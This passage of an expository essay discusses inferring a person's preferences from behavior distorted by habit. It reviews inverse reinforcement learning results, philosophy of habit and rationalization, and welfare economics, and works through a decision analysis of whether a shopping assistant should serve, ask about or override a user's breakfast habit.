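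In predicting text, programs that only tracked which words tend to follow which had long beaten programs built on grammar. Steinhardt and Evans use this example to show that the right explanation may not predict best for a long time, though they accept as reasonable the argument that it will win in the end because it also gets the details right. They suggest concentrating on the few predictions that are closely tied to reward. For the worker, those are predictions about the online orders and the first breakfasts after her taste changed. An assistant that scores itself on average accuracy would give them very little weight.

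They also question how somebody decides, before inference begins, what counts as an action. Suppose an attacker strikes a pilot, who hits back by reflex. Whether the blow is evidence of the pilot's values depends on what happened in the pilot's head beforehand, which a video would not show. Whoever records "chose pastry" in a log has already made the same kind of decision about the worker, by describing a movement of her arm as a choice.

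### Why behavior alone cannot separate reward from the way people pursue it

Perhaps a long enough record, covering enough different situations, would make the right explanation stand out. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that it would not. They grant the observer perfect knowledge of the person's policy, so that there is nothing left to learn by watching. They call whatever turns a reward function R into a policy a planner, p, and include in it all of the person's biases and habits. (This is a broader use of the word than elsewhere in this text, where a planner predicts outcomes.) An explanation of the policy π is then any pair for which

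p(R) = π

Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function, some planner p produces π from that reward function. The proof is to choose the planner that produces π whatever the reward is. A person ruled entirely by repetition would be such a planner. An observer therefore can't rule out any reward function from behavior without assuming something about p.

A natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation, which is how scientists usually choose among theories that fit the same facts. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair, and find that it favors the wrong explanations. Three absurd ones are about as simple as any explanation can be. Applied to the worker, they are:

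- She wants nothing, and her behavior is a fixed routine.
- She gets a reward of 1 for doing exactly what she does in each situation, so she is perfectly rational and loves pastries at the counter and fruit online.
- She gets a penalty for exactly what she does, and always picks the worst option available.

Choosing the simplest explanation of someone's behavior is not even enough to tell whether a reward is positive or negative. If we reverse the sign of every reward in any sensible explanation and have the planner pursue the opposite of the rewards it is given, the new explanation predicts the same behavior and is hardly any longer.

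Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the absurd explanations are nearly the simplest, provided that the programming language can express a few basic operations briefly. They only conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complicated than these, and they support this by pointing out how much detail an account of human bias has to contain and how much people disagree about what is rational. Even without the conjecture, the reversed explanation is troubling because it is about as simple as the true one.

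This kind of ignorance can also lead to large losses. An earlier theorem implies that, whatever an assistant does, its loss is at least half the greatest possible loss under some reward function compatible with the observed behavior.

People nevertheless judge each other's wants all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" that they did not get from observation, such as what a roughly sensible person does. In the worker's case, we need such assumptions to treat her grimace as a sign of dislike, and even to believe her when she says that she has gone off pastries, because her words are behavior too. The mixture calculation assumed that her planner pursues her reward, that her habit doesn't, and that one reward applies to both occasions. Twenty choices were enough for a fair estimate under those assumptions, but no number of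 choices would be enough without them. The assistant's task is therefore still possible despite the theorem, but the assumptions need a justification that more data cannot provide.

### How accurate the model has to be

No assistant will have a perfect model of the worker. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that a slightly wrong model can give either a slightly wrong reward or a wildly wrong one.

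Their negative result concerns tasks with continuous actions, such as steering. For any model of a person and any set of observed actions, they construct a person whose true behavior differs arbitrarily little from the model, yet for whom the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half its largest possible value. The construction is contrived because the person's behavior differs from the model only at the exact actions the observer happened to record.

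The positive result says that if behavior depends on reward in a sufficiently regular way, then on average

squared error in the reward ≤ (2 / c) × gap between the true and assumed behavior

The gap is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, averaged over the situations the person meets. The constant c comes from the regularity condition, which requires the logarithm of each action's probability, plotted against the reward, to curve downward everywhere by at least a fixed amount. Hong and colleagues explain the condition informally by saying that if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding should never make them switch to vanilla.

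The worker passes the informal test but not the formal one. Once pastries are bad, making them worse barely lowers the chance that she takes one, because habit keeps that chance at 79% or more. The curve flattens where the condition requires it to fall more steeply, so the guarantee doesn't cover her. The theorem also assumes that the data would identify the right reward if the model were correct, and the ten mornings at the counter don't do that unless the share of habit is known.

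An error of 11 percentage points in the assumed strength of her habit is enough to reverse the assistant's conclusion about which food she prefers. Suppose the assistant watches only the counter, long enough to learn exactly how often she takes the pastry, and assumes that habit makes 79% of her choices. If habit actually makes 85% of them, she takes the pastry on 85.7% of mornings, and the assistant concludes that the pastry is worth 0.15 less to her than the fruit, when the true difference is 0.6. If habit makes 90% of them, the assistant concludes that she slightly prefers the pastry.

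Experiments give more grounds for optimism, though not about habits. Hong and colleagues simulated people who were shortsighted, misjudged the controls or were still learning a task, and found that small errors in the model of the person led to small errors in the inferred reward. They also asked ten people to land a simulated spacecraft, and the participants tended to crash because they misjudged gravity. The program's estimate of where the participants were trying to land improved steadily as its model moved from a near-perfect pilot toward their actual behavior. But a pilot who crashes is still trying to reach the landing pad, whereas the worker's habit takes her to the wrong food.

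### Methods from 2023 to 2026

Despite these results, the planner-only model remains the usual starting point. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) says the field's standard models of behavior are well known to be wrong in most applications. In August 2026, Rawat and Rust still described both fields they surveyed as assuming that people maximize expected reward. Their large-scale example is Google Maps, which used a model with 360 million parameters to infer drivers' preferences from 110 million trips, and improved its recommended routes by 16% to 24%. If some of those drivers kept to an old route out of habit, as some London commuters may have done before the strike, the model would have treated their habit as a preference.

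Some newer work still models the person as a planner, but one who may have an incomplete picture of the situation. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) describes someone who prefers a bakery but goes to a fast food restaurant because she doesn't realize she can reach the bakery through an unlocked building. In simulations, a program that inferred only reward assigned a high probability to such a person preferring the place she visited more often. A program that also inferred which shortcuts she knew about identified her preference correctly, even though she had reached her favorite place on only one of three trips. One hundred people who watched the same routes made inferences much like the second program's.

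*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) extends this idea to what people notice. It models a driver who simplifies a scene before planning. The driver picks a subset of the objects in view, balancing how well a plan based on them would work against the effort of tracking each one. Learned biases also affect the selection. For example, somebody who has always driven in southern California may have learned to ignore ice. The driver then plans perfectly, but only for the simplified scene. Given a record of the driving, the program looks for the bias strengths that make the record most probable.

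In a small grid world, the program recovered the simulated drivers' biases about ice and traffic cones well. It did less well with their biases about parked cars, because hitting one carries such a large penalty that drivers pay attention to them almost regardless of bias. In realistic traffic scenes, it recovered the biases of 215 simulated drivers and needed about 12 minutes of driving from each.

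Banerjee and colleagues also tried to use reward alone to explain the behavior of a driver who overlooked ice. They let a standard program add bonuses for driving on ice and adjust the noise and discounting as well. The fitted driver was more erratic than the original, sometimes failed to reach the destination, and mostly visited one of two ice patches that the original had crossed about equally often. So a planner-only model cannot always account for a bias with a strange preference, and the assistant can treat a poor fit as a sign that something is missing. It gets no such sign from the worker's ten mornings, because the planner-only model fits them perfectly.

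The method would suit a worker who takes the pastry because she never looks at the fruit. But it assumes the reward is known and infers the bias, while her assistant needs to infer the reward. Banerjee and colleagues leave inferring both together to later work, and all their drivers were simulated.

Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) come closer to a mixture of controllers in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*. They studied 52 people who crossed a simulated road on foot and 47 who overtook cars on a simulated highway. Their program trains several planners that share one reward function but plan different numbers of steps ahead, from 2 to 10 in the crossing task. A separate part of the program then estimates how much each planner contributes in each situation. The estimates might show, for instance, that people plan fewer steps ahead when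 a car is close.

On episodes it had not seen, the program correctly predicted the person's next action 64.7% of the time in the crossing task and 71.8% on the highway. A standard method that assumes unlimited foresight scored 54.9% and 62.9%, but a program that copied people without inferring any reward scored 68.9% and 79.4%. The reason to infer a reward is therefore to learn what would serve people in situations where nobody has watched them, not to predict their actions. These scores do not measure how well the program does that.

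It is also unclear whether the better planners led to a better reward. The program gives all of its planners equal weight while learning the reward and only afterward estimates which one people rely on in which situation, so that estimate doesn't affect the reward. The rewards from the new and standard methods had average correlations of about 0.75 on the crossing task and 0.86 on the highway task. Repeated runs of the same method agreed only slightly better on the crossing task and about equally well on the highway task. Both methods inferred a reward that favored walking forward over standing still in all ten types of situation the researchers compared, but people more often stood still in six of them. An assistant would look for this kind of gap between what people do and what they are inferred to want, but the study had no independent measure of what the participants wanted.

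None of the planners can act from an outdated value. Each one estimates the value of what lies beyond its planning horizon with a learned number, much like a cached value, but it learns that number from the same reward that the program currently attributes to the person. If Kim and colleagues' program were applied to the worker's behavior, it could infer that she plans only a short way ahead, but it would still have to infer that she gets some reward from the pastry.

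Other researchers model a person as switching between several goals. *Fitting Reinforcement Learning Model to Behavioral Data under Bandits* (2025) describes this multi-intention approach as one of the most notable recent advances in applying inverse reinforcement learning to animals and people. It would easily fit the worker's behavior, with one intention at the counter and another online. This amounts to the earlier objection that she has two preferences, and it gives the habit its own reward.

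### The missing habit

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have inferred an unknown reward from human behavior using a model with an explicit repetition habit. Researchers have built all the parts, but in separate studies.

Models of repetition fitted to human choices are fairly common. Legler and colleagues combined repetition with reward seeking in the grid task described earlier. Wagner, Wolf and Kiebel (2025), in *Action repetition biases choice in context-dependent decision-making*, ran nine choice tasks with 351 people and reanalyzed data from another 350. The more often people had repeated an option in its original context, the more biased their choices were. In experiments like these, the researchers set the payoffs, so they can measure how strongly repetition pulls people away from a known reward. The assistant has to infer an unknown reward from choices that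 repetition may have biased.

Simulations of daily life have the opposite gap, modeling habits without inferring goals from behavior. *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* gives its simulated people habits from a collection of 571 and scores each possible action by a weighted sum of its planned value and its habit strength. Stress, fatigue and mental load shift the weight toward habit. An assistant would need to run this kind of formula backward, from behavior to goal, but the program runs it forward from a goal that its users supply.

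| Study | Whose behavior | Does it infer reward? | Is there a repetition habit in the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peysakhovich | Simulated dieters | Yes | No |
| Banerjee and colleagues | Simulated drivers | No, the reward is known | No |
| Kim and colleagues | People | Yes | No |
| Legler and colleagues | People | No, the experiment sets it | Yes |

A researcher could probably make a first attempt with existing data. They could hide the target scores in the grid task from a program, have it infer them from the routes people took, once with a repetition term in the model and once without, and compare the results with the real targets. Because the true goal is on record, the test would measure the error in the inferred reward directly, which prediction scores cannot do. Even if this worked, the cafeteria case would be much harder, because the habit is months old, the reward has changed since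 it formed, and there is no record of the true reward to check against.

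## Judging which controller speaks for the person

An assistant could know exactly how much of the worker's behavior comes from habit and still not know whether the habit should count as evidence of what she wants. The earlier calculations assumed that only her planner pursues her reward. That assumption seems harmless for a pastry she has stopped enjoying, but harder to accept for some other habits.

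Two more invented people each have a habit that conflicts with a plan. A drinker pours himself whiskey every evening when he gets home, though he decided months ago to stop because he sleeps badly and his doctor is worried. He still enjoys the first glass but not the ones after it. A kind neighbor has talked himself into believing that help makes people dependent, and he means to stop giving it. Yet whenever he meets the old woman from the fourth floor at the street door, he carries her shopping upstairs. Most people would side with the drinker's plan and the neighbor's habit, so a rule that favors the same controller in everyone will misjudge one of them.

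### Trusting the planner

In 2012, Muehlhauser tentatively favored the planner because he thought the other two systems evolved as substitutes for planning that needed less computation. If cached values and Pavlovian responses only approximate what a planner with unlimited time would conclude, they are wrong wherever they differ from that conclusion, and an AI could ignore them without losing anything. Muehlhauser thought a person might, on reflection, reject the outputs of those two systems and embrace an extrapolation of the planner's preferences.

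The argument works well for the worker because her cached value of 0.91 is an old estimate of something her planner now estimates correctly. It also works for the drinker because his planner can account for delayed harm that his cached value barely reflects.

Yudkowsky distrusted the idea because it was so convenient for an AI meant to act on people's extrapolated wishes. He compared its appeal to a common reaction to the trolley problem, where people asked whether to sacrifice one person to stop a runaway train insist that there must be another way to stop it. He worried that somebody would throw out the two simpler systems and then find that love and friendship had been in them. For example, an assistant that served only the kind neighbor's planner would help him avoid the old woman.

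One reader of the proposal worried that if much of people's fun comes from things they do on instinct, a world built to their stated wishes might be dull. Muehlhauser replied that people would, on reflection, want minds that took pleasure in getting what they wanted. That may be true, but this solution requires changing people, and an assistant that orders breakfast has to work with what its user enjoys now.

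Another objection is that natural selection acted on what people did, which came from all three systems together, not from the planner alone. If parents were going to pick up a crying baby by instinct anyway, there was little selection pressure for their planners to value comforting it correctly. The planner might therefore have gaps that nobody has noticed because reflexes cover them. This is speculation, but it shows a weak step in Muehlhauser's argument. A system can need less computation than planning without being an approximation of it, and may supply something the planner lacks.

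### What habits could add to plans

In *Rationalization is rational*, Cushman (2020) argues that rationalization can be a way of learning from one's own behavior, though psychologists usually treat it as a mistake. To rationalize is to act first and then make up beliefs and desires that would have made the action sensible. People often go on to adopt them. Evolution has shaped instincts, culture has shaped social norms and experience has shaped habits, so all three tend to produce useful actions without any reasoning. An infant that crawls to a ledge and pulls back by instinct need not have any belief about heights. If it then explains its retreat by supposing that heights are dangerous, it gains a true belief, even though that belief didn't cause the retreat.

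Cushman compares this to inverse reinforcement learning. People apply something like the planner-only model to themselves and infer both beliefs and desires. He accepts that the inference often gets the causes of behavior wrong, and calls the result a useful fiction. If he is right, an assistant that mistakes a habit for a plan might still infer a desire that would be good for the person to have.

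It is harder to see what planners could learn from habits than from instincts, because planning and habit learn from the same rewards over the same lifetime. Cushman's answer is partly that people forget. Someone may recall that she liked a restaurant but not what she ate there. Planning also cannot follow every possibility, so habits may capture the value of steps it has missed. A tennis player who habitually rushes to the net after serving may realize, when she asks herself why, that getting to the net is a goal worth planning around.

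The philosophers Berthelette and Kalbach, in a reply published with the article, doubt that people can learn anything from their habits. They argue that a habit that works serves a goal the person already has. When a habit misfires, as when someone switches on the light in a room where a baby is sleeping, she says that she forgot about the baby and does not invent a reason. The worker might likewise admit that she took the pastry without thinking. But coffee drinkers in Mazar and Wood's study overestimated how much tiredness influenced them, which suggests that people do invent reasons when nothing has obviously gone wrong. Cushman answers that some habits grow out of a history of reward with no belief behind them at any stage, so the person may have something to learn from them.

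Researchers also disagree about whether people rationalize often enough for this to matter. In one study, experimenters led people to believe they had chosen one of two vacation destinations they had rated equally. According to Dahl and Waltzer, this raised the rating of the supposedly chosen place by only 0.08 points on a six-point scale. Stafford makes a similar complaint in *Evidence for the rationalisation phenomenon is exaggerated*. Cushman concedes that the effects are usually small, but points out that the experimenters had assigned the choices at random, so participants had nothing to learn from them.

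Dahl and Waltzer also challenge one of Cushman's main examples, in which pregnant women in Fiji avoid certain seafood because of a taboo, without knowing that much of it is toxic. In the original interviews, most of the women said the food could harm their babies, so they already had the belief that rationalization was supposed to give them.

Other replies accept that people rationalize but doubt that it teaches them much. Ellis and Schwitzgebel describe Dana, who gets too much change at a newsstand and keeps it, telling herself that a cashier who can't count shouldn't be selling newspapers. If somebody refuted that reason, she would find another, because her real reason is the money. Altay and Mercier think people rationalize mainly to protect their reputations. They cite a study in which some participants had to justify their decisions. Having to do so made people in Hong Kong more likely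 to choose a compromise option and people in the United States less likely to, in line with what each culture approves of.

Cushman responded by separating rationalization that serves a person's image from rationalization that improves her reasoning, and left open whether the same mental process produces both. An assistant would have trouble telling them apart. If the drinker says whiskey helps him unwind, he could have learned this from experience or be making an excuse.

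Even a successful rationalization might not give an assistant what it is looking for. Cushman measures usefulness by biological fitness and leaves philosophers to decide whether that is the kind of improvement they want. Cushman also grants that habits, norms and instincts go out of date, probably faster now than in the past. The worker's habit went out of date over a weekend. If she rationalized it by deciding that she must like pastries after all, she would replace a correct belief with a false one.

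### If the habit records only repetition

How much a person can learn from a habit depends on what the habit stores. Suppose the cafeteria serves only pastries for 60 mornings, then brings back fruit, which has a cached value of 0.6, and the worker has forgotten how the pastries tasted. With the earlier learning rate of 0.05, the pastry's cached value will be 0.95 if each one was worth 1.0 to her, but only 0.29 if each was worth 0.3. With β at 10, the probability that she takes a pastry on the first morning with fruit is 97% in the first case and 4% in the second. If she notices herself taking one, she has evidence of more than 20 to one that she used to enjoy them.

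If her habit stores repetitions, its strength is 0.95 in both cases, so her choice is no evidence. Cushman allows for such habits and considers them compatible with value-based habits, but the argument that habits carry information about what is worth wanting applies much less well to habits based on repetition.

A habit can still reflect a person's judgment, because people often start repeating an action for a reason. The neighbor may have picked up the old woman's shopping the first few times because he saw that she was struggling. His habit would then preserve a judgment his planner made before he talked himself out of helping. But that judgment would be old, and he might have changed his mind for good reasons. The drinker's habit could also preserve an old judgment, perhaps from a bad winter when whiskey seemed to help.

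### Acting better than one judges

We can also defend the neighbor's kindness without claiming that it is useful to him. In *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003), the philosopher Nomy Arpaly discusses Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn, a boy who travels down the Mississippi with Jim, a man escaping from slavery. Huck has grown up believing that helping a slave escape is stealing from the owner, and he resolves to turn Jim in. When he gets the chance, he can't do it, and he concludes that he is weak and wicked.

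Arpaly thinks Huck deserves moral credit for not turning Jim in. During the journey, Jim has talked to him about his hopes and fears, and Huck has come to see Jim as a person much like himself, although he never puts this into words or concludes that slavery is wrong. His reluctance comes from what he has noticed about Jim, so he acts for a good reason without recognizing it as one. He would not deserve this credit if tiredness or fear of the slave catchers had stopped him.

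Huck's case is about morality, but an assistant that infers reward has to work out what is good for the person. Arpaly makes a similar point about people's own interests with the example of Emily, a student who believes she should finish a doctorate in chemistry. Emily feels restless and unhappy in the program and eventually leaves on impulse, blaming herself for being lazy. But chemistry does not suit her, and her unhappiness is a response to signs of this that she has never put together. Leaving is more rational than her considered judgment that she should stay. In *Rationalization of emotion is also rational*, a reply to Cushman, Railton (2020) likewise argues that emotions carry information that people can recover by making sense of them.

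These examples show that a planner's verdict can misrepresent what a person cares about, but neither Huck nor Emily acts from habit. Huck has no practice in protecting runaways. His reluctance has authority because it responds to Jim, whereas a habit, by definition, continues regardless of what its outcome is now worth. An assistant could use this difference to interpret the neighbor's behavior. Suppose the old woman says she wants to carry her own bags because her doctor told her to exercise. If the neighbor then holds the door and lets her pass, his kindness was responding to her need, and Arpaly's defense applies. If he grabs the bags anyway, he has a habit of carrying shopping, which is much weaker evidence of what he cares about.

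This is outcome devaluation again, applied to an outcome for someone else. Oddly, it implies that the neighbor's behavior has the strongest claim to represent him if it isn't purely a habit. The worker fails the same test because she keeps taking pastries she knows are bad, and the drinker fails it too, at least from the second glass on.

### Where plans get their options and aims

Planning is not independent of the other systems, which makes it harder to side with the planner. A planner can only choose among options that come to mind, and cached values help determine which ones do. Morris, Phillips and colleagues reported this in *Generating options and choosing between them rely on distinct forms of value*, based on nine experiments with 3,972 people after exclusions.

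In the first experiment, 185 people imagined that they had just had dental surgery and had to avoid food that was moist, chewy or full of seeds. They had 30 seconds to choose a dinner, and then listed every dish that had come to mind, including those they had quickly rejected. They rated each dish for how much they liked it in general and how well it suited the situation. People thought of dishes they usually liked, and then chose among them by how well they suited the situation. Of the dishes that came to mind, 66% were above the midpoint of the scale for general liking, but only 49% for suitability. Of the dishes people chose, 85% were above the midpoint for suitability, and general liking had no significant effect on the choice.

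Liking and frequency usually go together, so a third experiment also asked how often people ate each dish. General liking predicted what came to mind almost three times as strongly as frequency did. Other experiments used months instead of food. Participants first learned that each month was worth between 1 and 12 points, and then had to name a month whose third letter came late in the alphabet. The researchers told them that the points no longer mattered, but months that had been worth more still came to mind more often. In a version designed to separate value from frequency, how often people had chosen a month made no detectable difference.

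The effect was modest. In the first of the month experiments, the odds of thinking of the most valuable month were about 1.4 times the odds for the least valuable one under the fitted model. People may also have misremembered what they considered. Still, the results suggest that past reward shapes what people think of, even if repetition alone shapes some of what they do. Habits of thought might therefore contain information about reward that habits of action lack.

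People also find these thoughts hard to suppress. When Morris and colleagues asked people which dinner they would least want, dishes they liked came to mind more than six times as often as disliked dishes did when the question was which dinner they would most want. This may be because people know more dishes they like than dishes they dislike. But a version that used months instead of dinners, which rules out this explanation, found a smaller effect in the same direction.

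This way of choosing is usually efficient. In the team's simulations of a person with 1,000 possible actions, the best strategy was to weigh only the 2 to 12 with the highest cached values, unless the situation never changed, in which case habit alone was best. But a good option with no history of reward may never come to mind. When the drinker wonders how to spend his evening, he may think of whiskey at home, whiskey at a bar and beer in front of the television. He can plan perfectly among these and still drink. He might have preferred a swim, but he has not been swimming for ten years, so he does not think of it. His choice shows only that his planner ranked one kind of drinking above two others, because it never compared drinking with swimming.

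*Why we should talk about option generation in decision-making research* makes the related point that options already seem more or less attractive when they come to mind. The way people choose among options may also depend on past reward. *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making* describes how people learn from experience which shortcut works in a situation and then apply it without comparing the options' values. An assistant that consults only the planner therefore relies on the other systems without knowing it. It could reduce their influence by suggesting options, as the written list of snacks did for the worker, but then its choice of options affects the answer.

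The planner's aims also have a history. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) begins by criticizing economists for treating a preference as a black box that turns a situation into a choice. This model cannot represent an addict who wants a drug and also wants not to want it. It also misdescribes three-year-olds who are given whichever tray of treats they don't point at. They often point at the tray with more treats even though they understand the rule, which under this model would wrongly imply that they prefer fewer treats.

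Sotala proposes that human values are concepts, such as friendship or fairness, that group situations in which a person has received rewards. The reward might be food, a pleasant emotion or a sense of having done right. Over time the concept comes to feel good or bad, and that feeling at least partly encodes the brain's value function, its estimate of the rewards likely to follow from each situation. Some values lose their appeal when the original reward stops, but others persist, and the person then values the thing for its own sake.

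An assistant built on this idea would first learn what a person finds rewarding and then map how she feels about different concepts. Where her values conflict, it would predict how she would resolve the conflict after considering it from several sides. It would also apply her values to its own conduct, so it could not alter her mind against her will to make her easier to please. Sotala admits that the outcome might depend on the order in which she considered her conflicts, so she may have no single set of final values.

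This proposal does not automatically treat any one controller as speaking for the person. When wanting and liking differ, Sotala tentatively gives more weight to liking, because wanting without liking resembles a compulsion. The assistant would then discount the worker's pastries and the drinker's later glasses, but not the drinker's first glass. It would count the neighbor's kindness if he felt warmly toward the old woman, whatever he thought about dependence.

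A value function learned from past rewards can go out of date, just as a cached value can. Sotala answers that feelings adjust to a person's present state, much as rats short of salt begin to like intense saltiness. That helps with hunger and thirst, but feelings about more abstract things may adjust slowly. Someone could go on feeling warmly about a career that stopped rewarding her years ago, and an assistant could not tell from Sotala's account whether this is a lasting value or an old habit of feeling. Sotala concedes that the account does not fully explain why people act against their higher-order desires, and that the brain may have several learning systems whose interaction needs further study.

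### Whether a choice can be a mistake

Economists face the same problem when they use choices to measure welfare. B. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel suggested still judging welfare by people's choices, but leaving out those made when something has misled the chooser. In their 2004 model of addiction, a person is in either a cold state, in which he weighs all the consequences, or a hot state, in which he takes the drug whatever he would otherwise prefer. Cues such as the sight of a bottle can trigger the hot state, and past use makes this more likely. To justify treating choices in the hot state as mistakes, Bernheim and Rangel cited evidence that addictive drugs disrupt the brain's forecasts of pleasure, so that people want the drug more than they will enjoy it.

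People in the model know about this weakness and will give something up to avoid the cues. An assistant can therefore get some evidence about the drinker from what he does to avoid them. If he keeps no whiskey in the house for weeks at a time, or takes a longer way home to avoid the liquor store, he is treating his own evening choices as mistakes.

In 2009, Bernheim and Rangel extended the approach to all kinds of choices. They count one option as better than another for a person only if she never chooses the second when the first is available. When her choices conflict, an economist may discard some of them, but only if evidence other than her choices indicates that she misperceived or misjudged her options.

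Applied strictly, this criterion doesn't rank either food as better for the worker, because she chose mostly pastries at the counter and mostly fruit online. Even if an economist discards every choice at the counter, the single pastry she ordered online keeps fruit from counting as better, unless the economist also has a theory of random slips. It is also unclear why the economist should discard the counter choices. If a cached value of 0.91 drives them, her brain is badly overestimating the pastry, much as an addict's brain overestimates a drug. But if they are driven by repetition, her brain isn't estimating anything, so the choices don't reflect a wrong forecast.

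The neighbor's case shows why evidence of a mistake matters. Like the drinker, he responds to a cue by doing something he had decided against, in his case helping the old woman when he is at the street door. An economist who discarded every choice triggered by a cue would discard his choice to help as well as the drinker's choice to drink. The stricter rule keeps his choice to help, because nothing suggests that he misjudges the bags, the stairs or the old woman. But it also keeps his decision to stop helping, and the method gives no way to choose between the two.

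In 2016, Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden rejected the search for undistorted preferences. They argued that economists who correct people's choices for error picture each person as a rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, and try to work out what that agent would have chosen. But psychology gives no reason to think that such an agent exists, or that removing a person's errors would leave her with consistent preferences.

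Infante and colleagues describe a man in a cafeteria who tends to choose cake when it is at the front of the display and fruit when the fruit is at the front. The display may not be distorting a true preference. They imagine someone with the same feelings as this man but with perfect information, unlimited reasoning power and complete self-control. He might still want cake more when it is in front of him. That wouldn't mean he had misunderstood anything or reasoned badly, because no rule of logic requires a desire for cake to be independent of where the cake is.

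This strengthens the objection that the worker may want different things at the counter and online. If so, both preferences are hers, and no further evidence about her brain would show that only one is. Bernheim has since argued that the economists' approach does not need an inner agent, only evidence that people sometimes misunderstand their options. His argument applies to someone who orders the wrong dish from a menu in a foreign language, but not to a worker who knows what the pastry will taste like.

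Infante and colleagues' argument does not imply, however, that every choice is equally good evidence of what a person wants. We can doubt that the worker wants the pastries she takes without assuming a hidden agent who prefers fruit. Within a minute of taking one, at the same counter, she bites into it, grimaces and says that she has gone off them. That reaction conflicts with her choice, and it is as much a part of her as the reach of her hand.

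The same kind of evidence counts against the drinker's second glass of whiskey, which he pours but does not enjoy. It doesn't settle the question of the first, which he enjoys every evening and regrets every morning. His planner can predict both the pleasure and the bad night's sleep, but he judges their relative importance differently in the evening and the next morning.

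## Choosing whether to serve a habit, ask about it or override it

Nobody can tell an assistant whether the drinker's first glass is a mistake, but if it does his shopping, it still has to decide whether to reorder the whiskey. The worker's assistant faces a similar decision every morning. From mildest to strongest, it could:

1. serve the habit by ordering the pastry;
2. ask her what she wants;
3. change the cue, for example by moving pastries off the first screen of the ordering app;
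4. offer a commitment that she can refuse, such as a standing order for fruit;
5. change what the habitual action delivers, so that the button she always taps brings fruit;
6. override her by ordering fruit after she has asked for a pastry.

### The case for each option

The main reason to serve a habit is that it saves effort. *The role of habit in compulsivity* points out that habits automate behavior that needs no planning. In *Characterizing the Neural Correlates of Habit Expression* (Buabang, Suddell and colleagues, 2025), 30 people practiced some responses for one day and others for 14. With more practice, their brains prepared and made the responses more efficiently, but the participants also slipped into the old response more often when it was wrong. The argument from effort is weaker when an assistant places the order, because choosing fruit then takes the worker no more effort than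 choosing a pastry.

Asking the user about a habit leaves the decision with her and gives the assistant new evidence. It also uses some of the attention the habit was saving, and she may misreport her reasons.

The advantage of changing the cue is that the assistant does not need to know whether her habit stores cached values or repetition strength. Both are tied to a particular situation, so neither should have much influence in an unfamiliar one. If she still likes pastries, she can find them with an extra tap. But the habit remains intact and will probably return if the old screen does, and she may not realize that somebody has steered her.

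A commitment lets her decide when neither the counter nor the smell of baking affects her. If she accepts a standing order for fruit, she probably regards her morning choices as mistakes.

Changing what the button delivers spares the worker from relearning a routine. *The neural basis of habit formation measured in goal-directed response switching* (Michiels, Man and colleagues, 2026) found that switching to a new response slowed people more when they had practiced the old one heavily. The worker could keep her old movement and get a better breakfast. If her habit stores repetitions, it would now help her. If it stores rewards, the button's cached value would sink from 0.95 toward 0.6, probably still high enough for her to keep tapping it. She has to know about the change, however, or the assistant is tricking her.

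Overriding a habit makes sense when the harm is serious and there is no time to ask. If the worker is allergic to nuts and the bakery recalls a batch because it contains them, the assistant should block her order even if she has already tapped the button. She would agree as soon as she heard the reason. For an ordinary breakfast, the assistant nearly always has time to ask.

### What a question is worth

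Let p be the probability that the pastry is a stale habit and worth 0.6 less to her than fruit. With probability 1 − p she still wants it, and it is worth 0.28 more, as the planner-only model inferred. The pastry's expected advantage over fruit is then

0.28 × (1 − p) − 0.6 × p = 0.28 − 0.88p

This is positive, and serving is better than overriding, only when p is below 0.32. The assistant should prefer fruit even when the habit is somewhat less likely than not to be stale, because wrongly serving the habit is about twice as bad as wrongly withholding a pastry she wants.

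Suppose the interruption from a question is a loss of 0.05 to her, and her answer is always right. Asking beats serving when 0.6p is greater than 0.05, and beats overriding when 0.28(1 − p) is greater than 0.05, so it is the best choice when p is between about 0.08 and 0.82. The table shows how much each choice loses on average compared with an assistant that already knew what she wanted. The last column assumes her answers are right 80% of the time and the assistant follows them.

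| p | Serve | Override | Ask, reliable answer | Ask, 80% reliable answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 0.32 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.16 |

At p = 0.32, where the assistant has no reason to prefer one food over the other, an 80% reliable answer still gains about 0.06 after subtracting the penalty for asking. But the range of p where asking is best shrinks to about 0.20 to 0.51.

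Whether a question is worth asking can depend on its wording. In the earlier example, p was 0.47 after Monday's pastry, and hearing that she had been in the mood for one lowered it only to about 0.37. The assistant would still order fruit, so asking for her reasons would waste her time. Asking whether she enjoyed the pastry would cut the expected loss from 0.15 to 0.09 if her answers are right 90% of the time.

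These figures are for a single morning. If one answer holds for 20 mornings, asking is better than serving the habit even when p is only 0.005. Relearning also matters less over a longer period. If switching to fruit inconveniences her by 0.1, p has to exceed 0.43 to justify the switch for one breakfast, but only about 0.32 if that inconvenience is spread over 20.

### Paying phone users to stop, and letting them stop themselves

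Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, tested two of these options on about 2,000 American adults, whose phones recorded their use of web browsers and five apps, including Instagram and YouTube. For three weeks, one treatment changed the consequences of a habitual action by paying people $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use. The other let people commit to a daily limit for each app if they chose. A limit took effect the next day, and in most cases people could not lift it on the spot.

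The payments cut use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. In the three weeks after the payments ended, people still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the comparison group, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that. Allcott and colleagues call this habit formation, in the economists' sense that using something now increases demand for it later. In their model, past use changes how much people get out of the apps. A planner whose tastes shifted like this would behave similarly, so the experiment does not show that people kept using the apps regardless of what the apps were worth to them.

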